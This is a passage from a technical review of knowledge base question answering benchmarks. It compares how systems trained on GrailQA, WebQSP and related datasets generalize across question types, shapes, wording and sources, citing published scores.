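Joint training has since produced a clear gain on WebQSP when the second dataset was more closely related. *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) describes RoG, a question-answering system built on a fine-tuned large language model. Training it on both WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, instead of on WebQSP alone, raised the share of WebQSP questions with a correct top answer from 81.5% to 85.7%, and F1 from 61.8 to 70.8. ComplexWebQuestions was built from WebQSP, so the two share many relations and labelling conventions. The gain shows that a modern system can learn from two benchmarks at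 once, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks with different origins.

In *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset*, Walter and Bast (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment on Wikidata. They took queries that people had sent to Wikidata's public query service and had a language model repair them and write matching questions. They then used about 83,000 of the resulting pairs to train a system based on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared this with training on the existing Wikidata benchmarks and on all the data combined, adjusting the length of training so that each version processed the same number of examples. The scores are F1. QALD-10 is a small benchmark of questions that people wrote and experts labelled with queries.

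| Tested on | Trained on existing benchmarks | Trained on query logs | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions (Wikidata version) | 90.5 | 41.4 | 90.4 |
| WebQSP (Wikidata version) | 78.2 | 54.5 | 78.1 |
| QALD-10 | 32.4 | 49.9 | 40.3 |
| Questions from the query logs | 6.8 | 57.6 | 56.9 |

Adding tens of thousands of varied examples did not improve scores on SimpleQuestions or WebQSP, much as in the older experiment. The system that scored 90.5 on SimpleQuestions scored 6.8 on questions based on logs of what people had asked the query service. On QALD-10, training on the logs alone worked better than training on the existing benchmarks, which include QALD-10's own training questions. Training on both kept less than half of that gain.

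Walter and Bast argue that the log-trained system scores low on SimpleQuestions and WebQSP largely because of conventions peculiar to those benchmarks, which is a broader version of the "profession" problem. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the two systems' queries and results without seeing the labelled query. On SimpleQuestions it preferred the log-trained system for 46.9% of questions and the other system for 28.1%, and the rest were ties. On WebQSP the figures were 51.1% and 33.1%. A judge without an answer key may favour queries that look more thorough, and the query it prefers may still be wrong. The comparison therefore supports their explanation but does not show how much of the 49-point gap on SimpleQuestions is due to these conventions.

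## GrailQA: a benchmark designed to test generalization

Han and colleagues compared benchmarks that were not designed for comparison, so when a score fell they had to infer the cause. Gu and colleagues built GrailQA to make some of that inference unnecessary. Its questions all come from one KB and one production process, but its test set separates questions like those in the training data from questions that require something new.

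### Why more training data is not enough

Machine learning usually assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning both are random draws from the same source. If the training questions are a fair sample of what users will ask, a high test score is a good predictor of how well the system will answer them.

Gu and colleagues argue that no one can collect such a sample for a large KB. Freebase Commons has 6,265 relations and 2,038 classes, and a question can combine several of them. There are about 39 million ordered pairs of relations and 246 billion ordered triples. Most of these make no sense as queries, because the first relation has to lead to the kind of thing the second one applies to. But there are probably still far more meaningful combinations than annotators could cover.

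A developer could instead launch a system, label the questions it fails on, and retrain it. Gu and colleagues reply that each round would bring new questions outside the training data, so users would keep running into failures. They conclude that a system must be able to generalize beyond its training data. Their argument is about possible questions, though, and doesn't show how many of the uncovered ones people would actually ask.

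### The three levels

Let S be the set of all schema items. Gu and colleagues include functions such as counting in it, along with relations and classes. Let S_train be the items that occur in the training queries, and S_q the items in the correct query for a question q. The levels are then:

- **I.i.d. generalization:** S_q ⊆ S_train for every test question, and the test questions follow the same distribution as the training questions.
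- **Compositional generalization:** S_q ⊆ S_train for every test question, but the logical form of q does not occur in training.
- **Zero-shot generalization:** for every test question, S_q contains at least one item that is not in S_train.

Suppose some training questions ask which theaters hold at least a certain number of people, others ask where a play was staged, and others ask what a person has produced. "Which theaters hold at least 5,000 people?" is an i.i.d. question. "Which theaters that hold at least 10,000 people have staged something produced by Bob Boyett?" is compositional, because the training questions cover all the parts but never combine them. "Who created this television program?" is zero-shot if no training query uses the relation between a program and its creator.

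The definitions depend only on the query, so unfamiliar wording does not change a question's level. Gu and colleagues treat variation in wording as a separate challenge.

### How the questions were made and divided

Crowd workers paraphrased the plain version of each generated query until there were five acceptable paraphrases. About four other workers judged each paraphrase, and Gu and colleagues discarded it if fewer than 75% of them thought it kept the meaning or fewer than 60% found it fluent. This removed 17.4% of the paraphrases and left 29,457 sentences, including the plain versions, for 4,969 query templates.

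A program then filled each template with different entities and matched the resulting queries with sentences written for that template, favouring queries and sentences it had not used yet. This produced 64,331 questions, so each sentence appears about twice on average, with different names in it. In a manual check of 100 templates, 3 of the plain questions and 12 of 576 paraphrases had the wrong meaning.

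The training set has 44,337 questions, the validation set 6,763 and the test set 13,231. In both the validation and test sets, a quarter of the questions are i.i.d., a quarter are compositional and half are zero-shot. For the zero-shot questions, Gu and colleagues held out entire domains, such as American football, with five for validation and ten for the test. This is stricter than the definition requires, since a single unseen relation would make a question zero-shot.

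The overall GrailQA score depends on these proportions, so the scores for each level are more informative. Each level also mixes question structures, and simple ones dominate the benchmark. The later GrailQA++ addresses this skew. Because the same pool of annotators worded the questions at all three levels, even the zero-shot questions do not test whether a system can handle questions from another source.

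### What an ordinary test split hides

Gu and colleagues tested two of their own systems, Transduction and Ranking. Transduction writes a logical form piece by piece, choosing each piece from a list of items within two steps of the question's entities in the KB's schema. Ranking lists every query that starts from one of those entities and uses up to two relations, with or without a count, then picks the query that best fits the question.

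Each system came in two versions. One used GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which a word has the same vector wherever it appears. The other used BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that computes a word's vector from the surrounding text. BERT received the question and the names of the candidate schema items together as input, so it could relate the two. The table shows F1 on the test set.

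| | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transduction with BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Transduction with GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Ranking with BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranking with GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

An ordinary random split would have produced only scores like the i.i.d. ones in the first column. There, BERT raises Transduction's score by 2.3 points, while Ranking scores 0.3 points higher with GloVe than with BERT. On zero-shot questions, BERT adds 26.2 points to Transduction and 21.9 to Ranking. A researcher with only the i.i.d. scores could reasonably have kept Ranking with GloVe, which is simpler, and would have had no sign that it does much worse than the BERT version on unfamiliar domains.

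The GloVe version of Transduction tended to choose relations it had seen in training. For "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?", it chose the relation between a sports team and its stadium over the unseen relation between a football game and its home team. HR-BiLSTM had made the same kind of mistake when Wu and colleagues reshuffled SimpleQuestions.

Gu and colleagues credit the improvement to BERT's pretraining on general text, but pretraining alone is not enough. In *FC-KBQA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-base, a later pretrained language model, to turn GrailQA questions directly into logical forms. On the validation set, its F1 was 64.1 on i.i.d. questions, 29.0 on compositional ones and 0.3 on zero-shot ones. Their full system also uses T5, but it first searches the KB for relations and classes that might fit the question and gives the model those that connect.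 It scored 91.5, 77.3 and 83.1 on the same three types. A model can hardly produce the name of a relation that never appeared in its training data, however much general text that data included, so it also needs to be given the candidates.

Gu and colleagues examined 100 errors made by the Ranking system with BERT. In 34, the correct query was not among the candidates, mostly because it was too complex for the system to list. Another 33 were entity-linking errors. Choosing the wrong relation was only the third most common problem, with 26 errors, even though the benchmark has so many unseen relations.

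### How the levels compare in later systems

Reporting the levels separately also shows where new systems have improved. The scores below are F1 on the same hidden test set. The ReTraCk scores come from Zhang and colleagues. The scores for RnG-KBQA and SG-KBQA come from *Beyond Seen Data* by Gao, Lau and Qi (2025), who developed SG-KBQA.

| | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
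| Ranking with BERT (2021) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| ReTraCk (2021) | 87.5 | 70.9 | 52.5 |
| RnG-KBQA (2022) | 89.0 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| SG-KBQA (2025) | 91.6 | 85.1 | 80.8 |

ReTraCk beat Ranking by 20.5 points on i.i.d. questions but was 3.2 points worse on zero-shot questions. An ordinary split would have shown only the large gain. SG-KBQA, which was still first on the official leaderboard in March 2026, scores about 25 points higher than Ranking on both kinds of question. The gap between its i.i.d. and zero-shot scores is therefore 10.8 points, close to Ranking's 11.3 in 2021.

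More recent work has focused on the unfamiliar questions. Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering*, had a language model do some of its reasoning in internal vectors before choosing particular relations. Adding this step raised validation F1 from 78.0 to 80.9 on compositional questions and from 82.7 to 84.1 on zero-shot questions, but lowered it from 93.2 to 92.8 on i.i.d. questions.

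The three levels describe how a question relates to GrailQA's training set, not how difficult it is. Ranking with BERT did slightly better on zero-shot questions than on compositional ones, and the order can reverse completely for a model that was never fine-tuned on GrailQA. *GAPD* (2026) reports validation scores for GLM-5, a large language model that received only a prompt. Its F1 was 62.1 on i.i.d. questions, 64.4 on compositional ones and 75.5 on zero-shot ones.

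This result suggests that the zero-shot questions are easier in themselves. If so, the gap between levels understates how much unfamiliar relations lower a fine-tuned system's score. The gap has the same weakness as a source drop, because it compares scores on different test questions. One model's scores are weak evidence of how large the bias is.

### Changing the wording or the names

A system may correctly answer only some of the questions that use a given relation. To look for such failures, Gu and colleagues computed the upper and lower bounds described earlier for groups of questions that share a query template and for groups of questions that differ only in their entities.

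If a system gets three of the five questions in a group right, the upper bound counts all five as right and the lower bound counts all five as wrong. The systems received gold entities for this test, so entity linking could not have caused a failure on an unfamiliar name.

The bounds were generally closer for the BERT versions than for the GloVe ones. On compositional and zero-shot questions, Ranking with GloVe had a higher upper bound than Ranking with BERT. It got at least one question right in more of the groups (weighted by size), but was too inconsistent to score higher. Gu and colleagues conclude that GloVe's main problem is sensitivity to variation.

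The width of the gap depends on group size and overall accuracy as well as robustness. Large groups widen it because they are more likely to contain both a success and a failure, and a system that gets almost everything wrong has a narrow gap. Comparing systems on the same groups is therefore fair only if their scores are reasonably close.

### From GrailQA to WebQSP

Gu and colleagues also tested whether training on GrailQA helps with questions from another source. They converted WebQSP's queries into GrailQA's notation and tested the BERT version of Ranking on WebQSP, with and without prior training on GrailQA. In each case they fine-tuned the model on all of WebQSP's training questions, 10% of them, or none. They assumed perfect entity linking throughout. The table shows scores on WebQSP in percent.

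| WebQSP training data | EM without GrailQA | EM with GrailQA | F1 without GrailQA | F1 with GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35 | 0 | 43 |
| 10% | 44 | 55 | 53 | 65 |
| All | 59 | 60 | 67 | 70 |

The transfer score, an F1 of 43, is good evidence that something learned from generated queries carries over to questions people typed into a search engine. The zero it is compared with is a weak baseline, because a ranking model with no training for the task has little basis for choosing among what may be thousands of candidates.

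The middle row is the most favourable to GrailQA. The model trained first on GrailQA and then on a tenth of WebQSP's training data, roughly 300 questions, reached 65, only 2 points below the model trained only on WebQSP's full training set. For a developer who can label only a few hundred questions, training on GrailQA first would have made up for most of the other 2,800. With the full WebQSP training set, it still added 3 points of F1 and 1 of EM.

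The experiment gives much less support to the idea that a system trained on GrailQA already covers WebQSP. The target drop is 67 − 43 = 24 points of F1, and also 24 points of EM. Training on only those 300 or so WebQSP questions gave an F1 of 53, 10 points more than training on GrailQA's tens of thousands of questions. GrailQA also contains over five times as many relations as WebQSP, but its size and breadth did not make up for the difference between the two sources.

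The experiment does not show what explains that difference. Gu and colleagues call the setting without WebQSP training "zero-shot", but they use the term differently in their three levels, and they do not report how many WebQSP questions need a relation that is absent from GrailQA's training data. Some of the 24 points may also come from labelling conventions that a model can learn only from WebQSP, like the "profession" label that misled systems trained on SimpleQuestions. Entity linking does not explain the difference, because the model had the correct entities. Other researchers later tested stronger GrailQA-trained systems on three other Freebase benchmarks, which provides broader evidence than this one model.

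### Applying the levels to other benchmarks

*Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (Jiang and Usbeck, 2022) reviews 25 datasets for five knowledge bases. It lists only four, including GrailQA, as suitable for testing all three levels of generalization. Three more allow i.i.d. and compositional tests, and seven allow only i.i.d. tests. The paper leaves the other 11 unclassified.

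These counts are rough because, for the Freebase datasets, Jiang and Usbeck relied on earlier literature instead of measuring the overlap between training and test queries. For example, the literature treats ComplexWebQuestions as i.i.d., but Zhang and colleagues found that 576 of its 3,519 test questions contain an unseen relation or class. RnG-KBQA scored 42.3 on the whole test set and 33.3 on those 576 questions.

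*A Two-Stage Approach towards Generalization in Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Ravishankar, Thai and colleagues, 2021) counts the test questions that combine relations from the training data in new ways. There are 45 among WebQSP's 1,638 test questions and 490 among the 1,000 in LC-QuAD, a DBpedia knowledge base benchmark that Gu and colleagues describe as randomly split. A random split can therefore contain a good test of compositional generalization, but a single overall score doesn't show how a system performs on it.

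For datasets without enough such questions, Jiang and Usbeck propose dividing the existing questions again so that some relations or combinations occur only in the test set. Nobody has to write or label new questions. They tried this on LC-QuAD, its successor LC-QuAD 2.0, and QALD-9, a small set of expert-labelled questions. Some systems scored lower on the new splits and some scored higher. These results are hard to interpret because a new split changes both the training and test questions, and the new test questions may be easier.

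Ravishankar and colleagues tested the idea in a more controlled way, with clearer results. They used MetaQA, a large set of film questions on which most systems scored above 90%. From the training questions with two relations, they removed all those that go from an actor through a film to its director, or from a director through a film to its actors, but they kept the individual relations in the training data. They compared EmbedKGQA, which ranks entities directly as possible answers, with their own system, which writes a query. The two had scored almost equally well on the original test. After the removal, EmbedKGQA's top answer was correct for 99.0% of the questions with familiar combinations and 50.0% of those with the removed combinations. Their own system scored 99.9% and 99.7%.

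A new split can reveal a weakness that did not show up on the old one, as also happened when Wu and colleagues reshuffled SimpleQuestions. But the questions stay the same. MetaQA's knowledge base has nine relations, and WebQSP covers only about a tenth of those in Freebase Commons, however it is divided. The wording still comes from the same source and the labels still follow the same conventions, so a system can pass all three levels on a re-split benchmark and still lose points on another benchmark. Holding out relations also leaves fewer training questions, which matters for a set as small as QALD-9.

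Benchmark builders still use the levels, but not always with the original definitions. *HOME-KGQA* (2026), a benchmark about household activities, has a compositional test in which every query contains an operator, such as a count or a minimum, that is missing from the training data. Gu and colleagues count functions as schema items, so these questions would be zero-shot by their definition.

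## GrailQA-trained systems on three other Freebase benchmarks

By 2022, the best systems scored above 80 F1 on GrailQA's zero-shot questions when given the correct ("gold") entities. Khosla, Dutt and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reasons for Non-generalizability of KBQA systems*, tested whether GrailQA-trained systems could also handle other Freebase benchmarks. They ran four such systems on GraphQuestions, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions without further training, supplying gold entities throughout.

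Two of the systems are the BERT versions of Ranking and Transduction that Gu and colleagues published with GrailQA. The other two, RnG-KBQA and ArcaneQA, came later and score much higher on GrailQA.

### How RnG-KBQA and ArcaneQA work

Ranking's list of candidates leaves out superlatives, comparisons and longer queries, because a fuller one could run to over two million entries for a single question. Ye, Yavuz and colleagues (2021), in *RnG-KBQA*, kept the short list but added a model that can alter its entries:

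1. As in Ranking, the system lists the queries that follow up to two relations from each entity in the question.
2. BERT reads the question together with each query on the list and scores how well they match.
3. The language model T5 reads the question and the five best queries, then writes a final query, which may be one of the five or an altered version.
4. The system runs T5's suggestions in order until one returns an answer. If none does, it uses the query that BERT ranked highest.

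For "what is the shortest recording by samuel ramey?", the best query on the list retrieves all of Ramey's recordings. T5 adds the condition that the length must be the minimum.

Gu and Su (2022) introduced ArcaneQA, which doesn't use the list. It writes a query in small pieces and runs each finished piece on Freebase, and the result determines what can come next. For instance, only four relations can be followed from the entity Tulum Valley, so BERT has to compare the question with just those four. This lets the system build longer queries and superlatives. It took 5.6 seconds per question, compared with 82.1 for RnG-KBQA.

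### The order of the systems changes

The table shows F1 for systems trained only on GrailQA. The GrailQA scores are for its validation set.

| Tested on | RnG-KBQA | ArcaneQA | Ranking | Transduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 86.7 | 84.6 | 72.2 | 53.8 |
| GraphQuestions | 69.3 | 56.2 | 50.1 | 24.9 |
| WebQSP | 39.9 | 17.6 | 43.9 | 19.5 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.8 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 6.1 |

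Every system did worse on the other three benchmarks than on GrailQA, and in eight of the twelve cases it lost more than half its F1. Ranking's 43.9 on WebQSP is close to the 43 that Gu and colleagues had reported for the same system. They had presented that result as a success because the system had seen no WebQSP questions, but it looks like a failure when Khosla and colleagues compare it with the system's GrailQA score.

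RnG-KBQA beats Ranking by 14.5 points on GrailQA, but Ranking is ahead on WebQSP by 4.0 points of F1 and 1.1 of EM. Ranking's lead is small, but with about 1,500 test questions, chance is unlikely to explain why RnG-KBQA's large lead disappeared. Someone who needed a system for questions like those in WebQSP and had only GrailQA for training would have gained nothing by choosing the system with the higher GrailQA score.

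ArcaneQA drops from second place to last, but this result is less certain. Dutt, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *GrailQA++*, reran RnG-KBQA and ArcaneQA on almost the same zero-shot questions. On those from WebQSP, ArcaneQA's F1 was 28.7, twice the 14.2 in the first study, and they mention no change to ArcaneQA that would explain the difference. RnG-KBQA's F1 fell from 29.0 to 25.9. Ranking's F1 of 37.1 in the first study is higher than all of these scores.

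### How much training on the other benchmarks would have helped

The falls in the table are source drops. Khosla and colleagues did not train the systems on the other benchmarks, so they give no target drops, but other papers report scores that allow a rough comparison. For WebQSP they are:

| F1 on WebQSP | Trained on GrailQA | Trained on WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| RnG-KBQA | 39.9 | 75.6 |
| ArcaneQA | 17.6 | 75.6 |
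| Ranking | 43.9 | 67.0 |

The target drop is 35.7 points for RnG-KBQA and 23.1 for Ranking. RnG-KBQA's drop is probably an underestimate, because Ye and colleagues had their WebQSP-trained version find the entities itself. The same applies to ArcaneQA. In 2023, the best WebQSP score Shu and Yu cited for a system not trained on WebQSP was still 43.0, while the best fine-tuned system had reached 79.6.

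With WebQSP training, RnG-KBQA is well ahead of Ranking again, so the reversal comes from what the systems learned on GrailQA rather than from a feature of WebQSP that always favours Ranking. RnG-KBQA's rewriting step may be one cause. Even after training on WebQSP, T5 sometimes spoiled a correct query by adding a condition that was not in the question, as in "what team does heskey play for?". A T5 trained on GrailQA may do this more often on WebQSP. Scoring RnG-KBQA with and without the rewriting step would test this, but Khosla and colleagues report only the full system.

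On ComplexWebQuestions, most of the source drop seems to come from the benchmark's difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, RnG-KBQA scored 42.3 there, only 6.5 points more than the GrailQA-trained version. The real target drop may be two or three times as large as this gap, because the GrailQA-trained version was given gold entities, an advantage that Dutt and colleagues put at 10 points or more on GrailQA. Even so, it would be far below the source drop of 50.9 points.

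GraphQuestions shows no sign of a target drop. ArcaneQA scored 31.8 on it after training on GraphQuestions and 56.2 after training on GrailQA. Gold entities again favour the GrailQA-trained version, and the 31.8 includes 188 questions that Gu and Su counted as wrong because they could not convert them to the newer version of Freebase. Without those questions, the score would be 34.3. GraphQuestions also has little training data, and its test questions differ by design from its training questions. So a system trained on GrailQA can score 28 points lower on GraphQuestions than on GrailQA and still do better than if it had been trained on GraphQuestions.

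That leaves WebQSP as the one clear case in which these systems lacked something that the benchmark's own training data would have supplied.

### Unseen schema items and question structure

Khosla and colleagues found that 561 of WebQSP's 1,493 test questions (38%) need a relation or class missing from GrailQA's training data. The share in GrailQA's own validation set is higher, at 53%. Their definition of unseen is slightly stricter than the original. If the training data contains the relation from inventors to inventions, for example, they do not count the reverse relation as unseen.

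Calculated from the paper's averages and counts, RnG-KBQA's F1 on questions with no unseen items was about 88 on GrailQA, 77 on GraphQuestions, 46 on WebQSP and 40 on ComplexWebQuestions. The paper reports a fall of more than half even on such questions. By this calculation, that is true of ComplexWebQuestions and nearly true of WebQSP, but the fall on GraphQuestions was only about an eighth. Unseen items therefore lower the scores, but WebQSP is hard for the system even without them.

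As a stricter control, Khosla and colleagues compared zero-shot questions with the same structure. On those with a single relation, RnG-KBQA's F1 was 88.0 on GrailQA, 53.8 on GraphQuestions and 38.3 on WebQSP. The number of unseen items does not explain the gap either, because the GrailQA questions averaged 2.9 unseen classes and relations, while those from the other two benchmarks averaged 2.0. However, this count doesn't measure how obscure each item is or how clearly its name matches the words people use for it.

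Part of the loss on GraphQuestions was an artefact of RnG-KBQA's published code, which considers only the Freebase domains that GrailQA covers. When Dutt and colleagues removed this restriction, F1 on the one-relation questions from GraphQuestions rose from 53.8 to 69.9, closing almost half the gap to GrailQA. On WebQSP, the corresponding score fell slightly to 36.7, so the gap of about 50 points remains.

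Khosla and colleagues conclude that question structure does not explain the drop between benchmarks. Their figures support this for WebQSP but not for ComplexWebQuestions, which has no one-relation questions. Averaging RnG-KBQA's zero-shot scores for each structure in GrailQA, weighted by how common each structure is in another benchmark, gives the score the system would get there if only the mix of structures changed.

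| Zero-shot questions from | F1 expected from structure alone | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 86 | 86.0 |
| GraphQuestions | 78 | 55.8 |
| WebQSP | 77 | 29.0 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 51 | 33.4 |

By this estimate, structure accounts for about two thirds of the fall on ComplexWebQuestions, a quarter on GraphQuestions and a sixth on WebQSP. The first figure is the roughest. Almost half of ComplexWebQuestions' zero-shot questions have a structure that occurs only 18 times among GrailQA's, so a few lucky or unlucky answers could shift the estimate by several points.

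### The explanation by wording

Khosla and colleagues argue that much of what remains comes from wording. GrailQA's annotators worked from a query and tended to mention everything in it. For example, "What ship designer designed a ship that is designed by pete melvin?" mentions both the kind of answer and the ship that connects the two designers. A system trained on such questions may rely on these hints, which people typing into a search engine leave out. The WebQSP question "where did kevin love go to college?" also needs two relations, one from the person to a record of his education and one from that record to the institution, but it doesn't mention the record.

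Results on zero-shot questions that require a chain of two relations fit this account well. RnG-KBQA's F1 on these questions was 85.1 in GrailQA, 59.7 in GraphQuestions, 57.7 in ComplexWebQuestions and 14.7 in WebQSP. The WebQSP questions average 6.2 words, while those from the other three average between 10 and 14. The contrast between WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions is especially suggestive because ComplexWebQuestions' queries extend WebQSP's, although the relations in the two groups may still differ.

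Khosla and colleagues compared the wording of whole benchmarks on several properties. They counted common nouns as a sign of explicitness and measured readability with the Flesch score, which is higher for text with short sentences and short words. They used trained classifiers to score formality and grammaticality from 0 to 1.

| | RnG-KBQA's F1 | Words | Common nouns | Readability | Formality | Grammaticality |
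|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 86.7 | 11.0 | 4.3 | 65 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GraphQuestions | 69.3 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| WebQSP | 39.9 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 80 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.8 | 13.2 | 2.6 | 74 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

Question length and formality do not follow RnG-KBQA's scores. The two benchmarks on which it does worst have the shortest and the longest questions, and they lie at opposite ends of the formality scale. Grammaticality doesn't follow the scores either. The paper's text describes it as high for WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions and low for the other two, and the abstract lists it among the properties with a significant impact. But in the paper's table, WebQSP has the lowest value and GraphQuestions the highest.

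Common nouns and readability fit better, since GrailQA and GraphQuestions have more nouns and harder text than the two benchmarks with low scores. The noun count for ComplexWebQuestions is doubtful, however. When Dutt and colleagues counted again on the zero-shot questions, they got nearly the same averages for the other three benchmarks, but the ComplexWebQuestions average rose from 2.6 to 5.3, above GrailQA's 4.7. Capitalization may be the reason, because a part-of-speech tagger can easily take "rutherford" for a common noun and "Rutherford" for a name. If the higher count is right, a lack of explicit nouns cannot be what makes ComplexWebQuestions hard. Structure can account for much of the fall on that benchmark, so the noun explanation may not be needed there.

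A more basic weakness is that the study compares averages for four benchmarks. With so few benchmarks and eight measures, one or two measures are likely to correlate with the scores by chance. The benchmarks also differ in much besides wording, so the table shows only an association. Comparing individual questions would be better evidence, and Dutt and colleagues later did this with a regression.

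At least one of the other differences, WebQSP's use of unstated conditions, has little to do with style. For example, the query for "What was Elie Wiesel's father's name?" must specify that the answer is male, because Freebase records parents without distinguishing mothers from fathers. Of the three benchmarks they used, Gu and Su found such conditions only in WebQSP, and they had to extend GrailQA's query notation to express them. A system trained on GrailQA has no examples of them. If it returned both parents, it would get an F1 of 2/3 and an EM of zero, however well it had understood the question.

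### Rewording questions while keeping the answers

*Would You Ask it that Way?* (Linjordet and Balog, 2022) tested wording separately, using 250 questions drawn at random from GrailQA's validation set. At least three crowd workers rated how natural each question was and rewrote it if they saw room for improvement. Other workers then voted for the best version among the original and up to three rewrites. A rewrite won for 211 of the 250 questions, even though GrailQA's questions had already been through one round of paraphrasing and checking.

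Linjordet and Balog ran the GrailQA-trained versions of Ranking and Transduction on both sets. They gave each rewritten question the same entity links as its original, so names that were harder to recognize after rewriting could not affect the result.

| | Original EM | Rewritten EM | Original F1 | Rewritten F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 45.2 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 45.2 |
| Transduction | 29.6 | 20.8 | 33.9 | 25.1 |

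Both systems lost 8.8 points of F1. Because 39 questions stayed the same, the average loss on the rewritten questions was about 10 points. These losses are statistically significant at the 5% level, but not after correcting for the seven systems the study tested.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 78%, comes from another benchmark, DBNQA. A program generated its almost 900,000 questions about the DBpedia knowledge base by filling templates. A system trained on DBNQA could answer "What is the government type of wallis and futuna?" perfectly but fail completely on "What type of government does Wallis and Futuna have?". The best system's EM fell from 16.6 to 3.6. GrailQA's human paraphrases seem to reduce this brittleness somewhat, although the systems tested on the two benchmarks were different.

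Some of the 8.8 points may come from bad rewrites. One original question asked which past members of the group Labelle also sang a particular song, and the rewrite that won the vote was "What song is Patti LaBelle famous for?". The answer key stayed the same, so a correct answer to the new question would count as wrong. Linjordet and Balog do not estimate how often this happened. On the other hand, workers improving an existing question probably stay closer to its wording than someone typing into Google would, so the wording of WebQSP could lower a system's score more than these rewrites did.

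For Ranking, the loss from rewording is a little under a third of the 28-point drop from GrailQA to WebQSP. Wording is therefore one cause of the drop, but the experiment gives no reason to think it is the only one. The experiment did not include RnG-KBQA or ArcaneQA, so it cannot show whether wording explains why they lost more than Ranking.

More recent results for large language models are mixed. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) reworded 140 awkward questions from MCWQ, a Wikidata benchmark, to sound more natural, and the models' scores did not noticeably improve. But *Out of Style* (2025), which tested language models that answer from retrieved text instead of a knowledge base, found that changing the formality of the questions cut the share of correct answers on one dataset by 33%. The search step also found the right passages less often (recall among the top five results fell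 by 40%), so it probably caused at least some of the drop in correct answers.

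## GrailQA++: separating question structure from other causes

WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions differ from GrailQA in structure and wording, so a low transfer score on either dataset could come from both differences. Dutt and colleagues sorted Freebase questions by structure and built GrailQA++, a test set in which complex structures are as common as simple ones. Their results can be used to estimate how much of a drop in score comes from structure.

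### Sorting questions by shape

A query can be drawn as a graph. Its nodes are the named entities, the answer and any unnamed things in between, and its edges are the relations. Two queries have the same shape if their nodes can be paired so that all the edges match and the answer is paired with the answer. This comparison leaves out the names of entities and relations. It also leaves out functions, so a "how many" question has the same shape as the question without the count.

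The simplest shape has one relation between a named entity and the answer, as in "what radio station uses the middle of the road format?". A second shape links two entities directly to the answer, as white tea and Fujian are in "Which white tea grows in Fujian?". A third is a chain of three relations, such as a query that goes from vans to the transit lines that use them, then to the stops on those lines, and then to the lines that terminate at those stops.

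The table shows the six shapes that occur among the zero-shot questions in GrailQA's validation set, which Dutt and colleagues call the development set. E stands for a named entity, x for an unnamed step and A for the answer.

| Shape | GrailQA zero-shot questions | Share | GrailQA++ questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E → A | 2,809 | 77.9% | 620 | 16.1% |
| E → x → A | 559 | 15.5% | 889 | 23.0% |
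| E → A ← E | 135 | 3.8% | 424 | 11.0% |
| E → x → A ← E | 18 | 0.5% | 810 | 21.0% |
| (E and E) → x → A | 61 | 1.7% | 276 | 7.2% |
| E → x → x → A | 22 | 0.6% | 383 | 9.9% |
| Three other shapes | 0 | 0% | 459 | 11.9% |

Dutt and colleagues call a shape simple if it has one or two relations and complex if it has more. About 97% of GrailQA's 3,604 zero-shot questions have one of the three simple shapes. Only 101 are complex, so a system could fail on all of them and lose less than 3 points. The training set is similar, with 95% simple questions, but it includes over 500 examples of each of the three complex shapes drawn above.

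Other benchmarks have quite different mixtures of question shapes. In the shape (E and E) → x → A, two entities link to an unnamed node x, which leads to the answer, as in "what other rocket did the manufacturer of saturn int-21 and delta 2 create?". This shape accounts for 24% of the zero-shot questions from WebQSP but 1.7% in GrailQA. Freebase's use of separate nodes for performances probably contributes to this, because a question about the character an actor played in a film starts from two entities, the actor and the film, that link to such a node.

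### How GrailQA++ was made

GrailQA++ has 3,861 questions, all of them zero-shot for a system trained on GrailQA, and 50.1% of them have a simple shape. Dutt and colleagues took 665 questions from GraphQuestions, 567 from WebQSP and 1,934 from ComplexWebQuestions. The other 695 are new.

Each new question in GrailQA++ started with a chosen shape, and a program then searched Freebase for a query that matched it. For a chain, the program picked a random entity and followed relations from it to an answer. For a shape with several entities, it started from the class of the answer and worked outwards, checking at each step that a suitable entity existed. Choosing the shape first avoids a bias in GrailQA's method, which explores Freebase more freely and so finds short queries more often.

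Three annotators with experience in the field worded the questions. In a trial with 35 queries, all three agreed on 75% and at least two agreed on 97%. They disagreed mainly about how explicitly a question should refer to the things in its query, and decided that questions should mention the unnamed steps. This choice makes the new questions similar to GrailQA's and probably more explicit than those a user would ask.

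### How much of the fall comes from structure

Dutt and colleagues tested RnG-KBQA and ArcaneQA, both trained only on GrailQA, and gave them gold entities. RnG-KBQA scored 86.0 F1 on GrailQA's zero-shot questions and 38.6 on GrailQA++. ArcaneQA scored 81.7 and 32.5. Dutt and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the scarcity of complex question shapes in GrailQA, but the scores for individual shapes suggest that this explains only part of the drop.

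| F1 by shape | RnG-KBQA, GrailQA | RnG-KBQA, GrailQA++ | ArcaneQA, GrailQA | ArcaneQA, GrailQA++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E → A | 88.0 | 59.7 | 86.4 | 47.6 |
| E → x → A | 85.1 | 53.4 | 70.5 | 47.0 |
| E → A ← E | 86.2 | 51.9 | 75.8 | 34.7 |
| E → x → A ← E | 44.8 | 28.3 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
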